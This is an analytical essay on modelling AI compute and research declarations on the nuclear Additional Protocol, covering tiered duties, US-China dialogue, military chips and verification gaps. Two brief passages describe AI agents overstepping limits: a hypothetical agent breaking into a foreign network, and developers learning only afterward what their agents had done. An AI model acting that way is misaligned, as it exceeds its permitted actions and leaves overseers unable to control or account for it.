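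### A firm rule for chips and a mixed rule for research

An AI agreement should follow the Protocol's rule for factories and give states a firm duty to report computing capacity, whoever owns the chips. Data-center operators already know what equipment they have. Each government could require them to report within 15 days of the end of every quarter, the deadline US companies have for reporting nuclear exports. The government would then have several weeks to check the figures before sending its own declaration.

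Governments should have a firm duty to collect descriptions of research from companies that employ AI researchers or rent many chips, since officials can find these companies. Each company should have to file a short description of any project in a listed area, as Pinewater does. For individuals and very small groups, it would be enough for governments to make "every reasonable effort" to collect this information. Officials can't reasonably find every promising idea on a personal computer, so a firm duty covering all private research would put even honest governments in constant violation.

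Some cases would be borderline, and a company might split itself up to stay below the size limit. The rule could count companies with the same owner as one, and cloud providers could tell officials about customers that rent more than a set number of chips. If one of those customers had not filed a research report, officials would have a reason to send it the form.

Governments should require AI companies to report to them without waiting for a treaty. The United States took more than ten years to bring the Additional Protocol into force after signing it, even though it had regulated nuclear companies for decades. Starting early would let a country correct bad definitions and missing entries before another government relied on the information.

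## Should the leading AI states declare as much as everyone else?

The United States spent more than ten years preparing a nuclear declaration that the NPT did not require. The treaty lets five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, so a bomb factory in one of them would not be a violation. All five have Additional Protocols anyway, though most are much narrower than the model text.

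In an AI agreement, the states with the most chips should declare at least as much as everyone else. The nuclear-weapon states could declare little under the Additional Protocol because the IAEA was looking for secret programs in other countries, but in AI, those with the most chips are the most able to break a limit on training.

### Why did the weapon states sign?

One reason was fairness to other countries' industries. Inspections cost companies money and may expose trade secrets. In 1967 President Johnson offered to accept safeguards on American nuclear plants, except those important to national security, to show that the NPT would not put other countries at a commercial disadvantage. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, this offer was critical to persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

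The other reason was to gather information that could reveal secret programs elsewhere. Spain told Committee 24 in July 1996 that secret programs could, by definition, arise only in countries that had put all their nuclear material under safeguards, but that finding them required help from all other countries. If a weapon state sells centrifuge parts to Ruritania, the seller's export report can expose a gap in Ruritania's declaration.

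The IAEA staff's first three drafts of the Protocol applied only to states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Egypt wanted the system to be "universal and non-discriminatory". In October 1996 the nuclear-weapon states joined India in asking for a title that limited the Protocol to comprehensive agreements, while Russia warned that monitoring the weapon states' many facilities would be enormously expensive.

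By January 1997 most of the weapon states had decided to accept some measures. The committee's chairman said they were discussing which ones, and how weapon and non-weapon states could make their commitments with "a certain degree of parallelism". The Board would hear the weapon states' offers before it voted on the Protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Board could not have reached consensus without those offers.

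The final foreword lets each weapon state choose its own measures. Brazil had objected to this, and Australia wanted the weapon states to at least consult the IAEA first. China and Russia opposed the consultation requirement, and the committee dropped it.

### How the protocols differ

President Clinton promised to accept the whole Protocol except where it involved information or locations "of direct national security significance". Article 1.b of the American text contains this national security exclusion, and the United States alone decides when to use it. Article 1.c also lets the United States cite national security to limit what inspectors see, a right that states without nuclear weapons do not have. The State Department told the Senate that the country would have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some of them at civil sites, and that the IAEA accepted this.

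Most of Britain's duties, by contrast, apply only to dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, so it has less need for a general exclusion. The table uses the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2018). Britain signed this protocol because it was leaving Euratom, the European nuclear community that was a party to its earlier one. In the table, "linked" means linked to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

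| Subject | Model text, which the US follows apart from its exclusion | British text |
|---|---|---|
| Government research | All fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Linked research only |
| Buildings on nuclear sites | Every building | Omitted |
| Annex I manufacturing | Every location | Linked locations only |
| Uranium mines | Status, capacity and output | Status and output of mines that produce for such states; capacity omitted |
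| Less pure uranium and thorium | Large stocks, and trade for non-nuclear use | Large exports to such states and imports from them; stocks omitted |
| Exempted material | Quantities, uses and locations | Only material processed or used for such states |
| Waste | Changes of location and further processing | Only waste imported from such states or due to go to them |
| Annex II exports | To any country | To such states only |
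| Ten-year plans | General fuel-cycle plans | General civil fuel-cycle plans, linked or not |
| Private research in sensitive areas | All of it, with "every reasonable effort" | Linked research only, with the same effort |
| Places near a site | On request | Omitted |

A British factory that made control rods only for British reactors would not appear in the declaration. If it began selling them to Ruritania, Britain would have to report both the factory and the exports.

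Inspectors in Britain can request access to resolve a question about the declaration or to improve safeguards at plants the IAEA has chosen to inspect. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere if that would help them detect secret work in a non-nuclear-weapon state. They have no general right to look around a site just to check that nothing undeclared is there.

In 1997 France proposed much the same approach as Britain, including complementary access. Russia and China also offered to report on their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, but did not offer complementary access. The IAEA could compare these reports with other countries' declarations but could not use the Protocol to check them on Russian or Chinese territory.

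### India's protocol

India has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, so it is neither one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes nor a state with comprehensive safeguards. Its older safeguards agreements cover only particular plants and materials. India, Cuba and Pakistan strongly opposed applying the Protocol to such states. By Rosenthal and colleagues' count, about three-quarters of what the three countries said in Committee 24 concerned this objection.

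India signed an Additional Protocol in 2009, a year after the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members trade with it. India's protocol mainly covers nuclear exports and practical arrangements for inspectors. It does not cover fuel-cycle research or uranium mines, or provide for complementary access.

A country that rejects an AI agreement might similarly declare part of its computing in exchange for permission to buy chips. This partial declaration would be useful, but members of the agreement should not mistake it for a full one.

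### How much have they declared?

The IAEA keeps declarations confidential, but in 2009 the US Government Printing Office mistakenly posted the draft of the first American declaration on its website. The 266-page document described hundreds of civilian nuclear sites and activities.

Visits seem to be much rarer. In a 2008 planning estimate, the US government expected only about two a year under the Protocol. A low number makes sense because the IAEA has no secret American weapons program to look for. The State Department said one purpose of American participation was to help the IAEA develop techniques for finding undeclared work in other countries.

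Two visits a year would be far too few for AI. Inspectors could see Millbrook and one other campus while hundreds of data centers went unchecked.

### Where the chips are

In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI compiled a dataset of large AI supercomputers. About 75 percent of their combined performance was in the United States, 15 percent in China and 10 percent everywhere else. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and countries have built a lot since then, so these shares are rough. But if they are approximately right, an agreement that exempted the two largest powers would leave out most of the world's AI computing.

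The British approach would have nearly the same effect. If the United States used that approach for AI, it would report 20,000 accelerators exported to Ruritania and any joint research with Ruritania's universities, but it would not have to report xAI's Colossus 2 if only American developers used the facility.

Shares by location also don't show who uses the chips. Chinese companies rent computing capacity in other countries, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The host country could declare the chips, the customer's home country could declare what its companies own or rent abroad, and inspectors could compare the two lists.

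### Equal duties

The simplest design would give every state the same declaration form, deadlines and inspections. No government could complain, as Brazil and Egypt do about nuclear safeguards, that the strongest countries had written rules that bind only others. A company would also have less reason to move its chips to a country with weaker reporting rules.

Equal duties would waste effort, however. A country with 200 accelerators in two universities would need officials to file a chip register every 90 days, and inspectors would have to read it. Small countries might refuse to join because of the paperwork, or submit poor declarations that nobody had time to correct.

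Identical rules can also have unequal effects. A full declaration from Ruritania might reveal one campus and a few research projects, while one from the United States would describe much of the world's leading AI industry. American negotiators would probably demand exceptions, and giving every state the same exceptions would weaken the agreement.

### Duties that rise with compute

A second design would require more from states with more computing capacity. The thresholds below are illustrative.

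| National total, in H100-equivalents | Written declaration | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Yearly total and chip imports | To resolve a question |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | Full declaration | To selected sites |
| Over 100,000 | Full declaration, with operating data from large data centers | Routine visits to the largest data centers, and to other selected sites |

A state with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about a month to reach the MIRI draft's training limit. A state with 100,000 would need about seven hours, so inspectors have good reason to watch it more closely.

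Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose something similar for individual facilities, with routine visits to those in the top tier. Using facilities as well as national totals would be sensible, because a country with few other chips could host one very large foreign-owned campus.

The IAEA has long let states with very little nuclear material suspend most accounting procedures. The original arrangement suspended so many that the agency had trouble checking whether a state still qualified, and its Board tightened the arrangement in 2005. A state in the lowest AI tier should therefore still report its chip imports and accept visits if the figures don't match.

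Governments would also have an incentive to stay just below a threshold. The thresholds would have to keep falling as training methods improved, so states that had joined in the middle tier would move into the top one without buying more chips, and some would object.

### The United States and China first

Under the third design, the two largest powers would start by declaring their computing to each other. Negotiations are simpler between two governments than among many. Each government also has a strong motive to check the other's declarations, and its intelligence agencies can help.

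Mutual inspection has good precedents. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the Uppsala database, 95 percent of bilateral treaties had the parties inspect each other. Among multilateral treaties, 47 percent used inspectors from an institution, about ten times the share among bilateral ones.

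Under the MIRI draft, a US-Chinese Executive Council would run the agreement, but as many countries as possible would join. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can change the rules quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A bilateral agreement would therefore give the two countries limited time to bring in others.

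Those countries might resent joining an agreement they had not helped write. Some would have leverage, much as Germany and Japan did in 1997. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make essential chips, memory or chipmaking machines, so inspectors would need their export reports. These four could withhold those reports until the United States and China had said exactly what they would declare.

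The two leading AI states should probably begin with reciprocal declarations and then extend them to other states in tiers. The first two declarations should use forms that other countries could later adopt, and the agreement should set a date for inviting those countries. Otherwise the two states might get used to an arrangement in which they can monitor each other but nobody else can monitor them.

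### Would military chips be exempt?

Both governments would probably want a national security exclusion for military computing. In the nuclear case, the American exclusion does little harm to the NPT because the treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. An AI exclusion could defeat the agreement, since a military data center can train a forbidden model on the same chips a company would use.

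The amount of computing involved could be large. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and high-performance computing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for classified and unclassified work. At Millbrook's power use, that could support about 600,000 GB200 accelerators, equal to 1.5 million H100s. Together they could perform 10^24 operations in about half an hour. Civilian agencies would use some of this capacity, but even a small part would be enough to exceed the limit.

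Demand is likely to grow. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd 2026).

An exclusion would also weaken checks on civilian computing. If exporters reported more accelerators than Ruritania's register listed, Ruritania could say the missing ones were military and refuse further questions, so inspectors would learn nothing from the mismatch. Ruritania could give the same answer if inspectors found an undeclared hall of chips on a civilian campus.

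A narrower rule would let governments keep secret how they use military chips, but not how many they have. Each state would include these chips in its national total, which inspectors could compare with production and export records. Rivals could learn something about a country's military strength from the number of chips, though they could probably estimate that number from chip sales and power use anyway.

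Counting the chips still would not prevent forbidden training. The agreement could exempt a small number of chips and require militaries to install the rest in groups of 128 with restricted outside connections, as Scher and Thiergart describe. A military could still run existing models on these groups, but training a model with 10^24 operations would take one group of H100s more than seven months.

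Inspectors would have to visit military sites to check the cables. They could do this under managed access, with screens off and most equipment covered. Many officers would dislike this, but the visits to missile factories show that rivals can accept inspections of military plants when both sides gain from them.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are talking about AI but are far from exchanging declarations. They had held a first AI dialogue by 24 September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The next day, the White House announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both on 26 September but called the talks an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Both governments said the next exchange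 would be in November.

China's foreign ministry called its AI talks with the United States an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". So even if both countries agreed to declare their chips to each other, they might disagree about reporting to an international body.

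In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The exchange would be useful, but neither country would learn how many chips the other has.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the meeting included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor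 compliance. Counting chips would not help much, because the same chips can run systems that advise a commander or systems that act without one.

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the limit of what the current relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

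The incident channel could still lead to some of the reporting an agreement would need. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and they would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, for example, Chinese officials would want to know which data center it was running in and whether the operator had stopped it. The US government could answer much faster if it already had a register of large US data centers.

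## Which parts of the nuclear model have no AI counterpart?

Some of the Additional Protocol's strength comes from the physical properties of uranium. Uranium leaves dust wherever people handle it, but chips and models don't, and models, unlike uranium, can be copied over the internet. An AI agreement could therefore borrow the nuclear declaration forms and still lack some of the evidence that makes a false entry risky.

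### Dust on a cotton cloth

Inspectors invented swipe sampling in Iraq. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check* (2017), they could not take conventional samples at a bombed plant, so they wiped damaged equipment with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched. According to the IAEA, samples from Iraq also contained extremely depleted uranium that only electromagnetic separation could have produced. Inspectors used sampling until 1998 to check Iraq's final declarations.

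*Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* (Wagman 2022) describes the current procedure for swipe sampling. Inspectors first swipe their own clothes to record any particles they have brought with them. They work in pairs, so that one person handles the cloth, a 10-centimeter square, and the other handles the equipment. A laboratory then relabels each sample to hide its origin, and at least two laboratories analyze it. The laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material.

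The laboratories use two methods. Bulk analysis dissolves the whole cloth and measures the average composition, which takes three to four weeks. Particle analysis examines individual particles and usually takes a few days. Suppose a cloth holds 1,000 particles of natural uranium, at 0.7 percent uranium-235, and one particle of the same size at 60 percent. The average is still below 0.8 percent, so bulk analysis might miss the enriched particle, while particle analysis could find it. According to the IAEA, particle analysis can also show a particle's age and whether the material has been in a reactor.

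If Ruritania declared that its pilot plant had never enriched uranium above 5 percent, a particle enriched above that level would contradict the declaration but would not prove that Ruritania had lied. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles in Iran, and Iran said the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad. Two years later the IAEA reported that its results largely supported this explanation.

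*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no obvious AI equivalent of environmental sampling. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same afterward as one used to forecast the weather.

### What could replace the dust?

Inspectors could use several kinds of records instead:

| Record | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | When a hall was busy, and roughly how much calculation it could have done | Permitted and forbidden training can draw the same power |
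| Heat | That a building contains running equipment | Fades once the equipment stops, and adds little to a power reading |
| Network traffic | Whether chips exchanged data in the way training requires | Nobody can yet prove from it that a cluster ran only the declared work |
| Chip logs | Which programs ran, and when | Inspectors have to trust the chip and its maker, and some older chips may need replacing |

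Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would find it hard to classify a chip's work from its power use if the operator tried to fool them. Classification might be feasible if the operator gave inspectors temporary access to its code, because they could then learn how each kind of work affects power use.

Another weakness of most of these records is that someone has to install the recorder before the violation. A nuclear inspector can swipe a wall for traces of nuclear material years after the work has stopped, but an undeclared AI data hall would have no meter to read. Old electricity bills are the closest equivalent to those traces because the utility keeps them for its own reasons, though a hall with its own turbines may not have any.

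A finished model is also a trace, if inspectors can find it. The computation used to train a typical language model is roughly:

*training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments*

A model with 70 billion weights would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Inspectors could count the weights in the model's file but not the tokens used to train it, so they would have to estimate the amount of training from how well the model performed.

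At declared sites, though, a good meter would be more informative than swipe samples of dust because it would record when activity took place. A swipe doesn't show how much material a plant made, and the two plutonium particles found in South Korea took years to explain. For undeclared sites, the best substitute for swipes may be reports from people who worked there. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues point out that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

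The Protocol also offers a precedent for authorizing methods before they are ready. It provides for wide-area sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water, soil or plants across a region to look for undeclared nuclear work, but only after the Board has approved the technique and its procedures. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, China objected that nobody had shown it would work, and European states worried about rivers that flow past several countries' nuclear plants. Belgium asked whether a binding text should contain provisions whose implications nobody yet knew. The IAEA staff answered that including the provision would avoid having to amend the Protocol later. An AI agreement could similarly authorize network taps and chip logs, to be used only once its technical body had approved them.

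### Months for uranium, hours for chips

The IAEA plans its inspections around two sets of figures. One is the significant quantity, roughly enough material for one bomb after losses in processing. The other is the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these values:

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
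|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | The same amounts | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in irradiated fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |

The times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the non-nuclear parts of the bomb, and they leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Inspectors need to check plutonium metal more often than natural uranium because they would have less time to react if some disappeared.

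The AI counterpart of conversion time is the time needed to load a different program and finish a forbidden training run. At Millbrook, whose chips are equivalent to 90,000 H100s, the operator could change the program in minutes and reach 10^24 operations about eight hours later. If inspectors gave 24 hours' notice, the operator could finish the run before they arrived.

The contrast depends heavily on the limit. A run of 10^26 operations would take Millbrook about a month, which is within the IAEA's range for irradiated fuel. A higher limit would give inspectors more time but also permit more capable models.

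Written reports could not warn governments about an eight-hour run, even if states filed them every week. Only equipment that monitors the chips continuously, like the cameras and seals at nuclear plants, could do that. Declarations are better suited to the slower steps that come first. A state that wants a secret cluster has to obtain chips, find a building and connect the power, which can take months, so reports of exports and construction could arrive in time to be useful.

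### Copies without shipments

Copying a model's weights leaves no gap in an inventory, and sending them abroad involves no shipment that an exporter would report. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send in 27 minutes.

Late detection is therefore a more serious problem in AI. If inspectors learn that 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, a government may still be able to find and recover it. But when inspectors discover a forbidden model a week after it was made, they can delete the copies they know about but can't show that there are no others.

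Nuclear knowledge is easy to copy, but building a bomb also requires nuclear material. The smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge and bomb designs, and Libya had a set when it gave up its weapons program in 2003, but it still lacked the material for a bomb. Someone who copies a finished AI model, by contrast, has the product itself and needs only enough chips to run it. Running it for millions of users takes many chips, so a chip inventory limits how widely a state could use a stolen or undeclared copy. The inventory would do little to stop a small group that needed only one server.

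The best response is to keep the weights from leaving the data center. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the building strongly and closely monitoring what happens inside. Limiting outgoing data would help. At 10 megabits a second, copying out the two terabytes of weights would take more than two weeks, while the same connection could carry roughly 200,000 words of answers every second. Guards would also have to stop people from taking drives out of the building.

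Training methods are harder to contain because researchers can remember them. The agreement could require descriptions of new methods, despite the disclosure risks of any such list, but it could not be used to track who had learned them.

### A limit that weakens every month

A fixed limit on training computation permits more capable models every month if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by two-thirds a year. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate is almost the same, a halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

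If *r* is the yearly gain in efficiency and *t* is the time in years, a run at the limit becomes equivalent to an older run of this size:

*equivalent computation = limit × r^t*

The table shows how far the limit would drift over three periods. The longest runs from 1 January, when a project might start, to 15 May of the following year, when the state would report it in the Protocol's annual update.

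| Computation needed for the same result | After 90 days | After 1 year | After 16.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| Falls by two-thirds a year | 1.3 times | 3 times | 4.5 times |
| Halves every 5 months | 1.5 times | 5.3 times | 9.8 times |

On the middle estimate, by the time the declaration arrived, a training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that needed 4.5 × 10^24 operations when the project began. To keep the limit equally strict, the technical body would have to lower it from 10^24 to about 2.2 × 10^23 operations.

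The IAEA's significant quantities are disputed as well, but they don't shrink every year. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton bomb needs 6 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium if the builders have little technical skill and 3 if they have a lot. On the lower figure, the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms would be enough for two bombs, but the agency could settle that dispute by changing the number once.

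An AI agreement aimed at a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering its compute threshold. Baker recommends updating any threshold so that it continues to cover high-risk development as algorithms improve. On the middle estimate, that means lowering it by about 9 percent a month. Existing thresholds may rise instead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that governments intend the common reporting threshold of 10^26 operations to rise over time, so that it affects only a few of the largest systems. A rising threshold makes sense for a rule about whichever models are the most advanced.

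Better algorithms would undermine chip declarations less than training limits, because a register that covers nearly all accelerators would still cover them. But a cluster that needs a month to reach the training limit today could produce an equally capable model in about 10 days a year from now, so inspectors would have to pay attention to smaller and smaller clusters.

### No agreed route to a dangerous model

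When IAEA analysts read a declaration, they know what a bomb program needs. The agency has written this down in its physical model, a technical description of the steps from obtaining uranium ore to making weapon-usable material. The model lists indicators for each step, such as particular equipment and materials. Experts drafted it in the late 1990s and have revised it since.

Analysts use this knowledge to work out "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity. In an example from the IAEA's glossary, a state diverts declared used fuel, separates the plutonium secretly at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared location. The analysis covers what is technically plausible, not what the state intends. Analysts can then look for the missing step, so if Ruritania had used fuel and a plant that could separate plutonium, they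 would want to know about any laboratory that could make plutonium metal.

A similar path under an AI agreement that limits computation could begin with a state reporting 5,000 working chips as broken. The state then installs them in an undeclared hall and uses a published method to train a model above the limit. Inspectors could list indicators for each step, such as an unusual failure rate, liquid-cooling equipment sent to a warehouse, or a new power line.

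Computation is only an indirect measure of a model's danger. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, but nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Belfield notes that developers often discover what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors could confirm a model used fewer operations than the limit without anyone knowing whether the limit addressed the risk.

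The route to a capable model can also change. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the main stage of training, but expect that agreements may later have to cover the further training that follows it, or the computation a model uses when it answers questions. A list of indicators written for the main stage could miss a state that got most of its gains from later training or from computation during use. The parties should therefore agree on a provisional list and revise it often, while keeping the declarations broad enough that old entries remain useful.

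A declaration also depends on the signer knowing what happened, but in 2026 some AI developers learned only afterward what their own agents had done. South Korea's government said it had similarly learned late about its scientists' laser experiment.

### What do critics and supporters of the comparison say?

Many people have proposed nuclear institutions as models for AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an AI equivalent of the IAEA, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The Bulletin found some lessons in the comparison but also stressed the differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw explicitly on nuclear experience.

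*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. This is a strong objection to a single agency for all AI, because rules for medical software and rules for weapons have little in common, and a hospital regulator would learn almost nothing from a national chip count. The objection is weaker against a declaration that covers only large clusters and their supply chain, since officials could also write sector rules. It still affects any entry that depends on purpose, such as a code for non-AI use, because the same chips can serve almost any sector.

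A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it "likely a pipe dream" to create an AI version of the IAEA quickly enough to keep up with the technology (CNAS, 2023). This objection also applies to declarations. The American version of the Protocol came into force almost 18 years after the first inspections in postwar Iraq, and a list of AI equipment that took as long would be obsolete before anyone filed a report.

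Baker is more hopeful about the same history because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards first covered only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Improvements also came sooner when the IAEA's members could adopt them by majority vote than when each country had to ratify them. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete AI verification system whose legal powers are easy to extend. Declarations could begin with chips and large data centers, and the technical body could add categories later.

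Baker also argues that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large training runs would be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. Baker considered three types of system and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used version of each, including safeguards with an Additional Protocol. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because these systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and undetected violations would not be in the record. The argument also depends on chip verification features that still need research, and it assumes that consumer chips would not provide a way around the rules.

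Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Reports on manufacturing and exports could therefore be more complete for AI than for nuclear equipment, provided those few companies' governments take part.

That advantage would shrink if developers no longer needed so many advanced chips. Belfield says the case for nuclear-style institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or training spread across many small sites. Baker describes how a similar assumption weakened the 1971 safeguards. Their negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, but that did not happen in Iraq, and the IAEA had no other good way to look for them.
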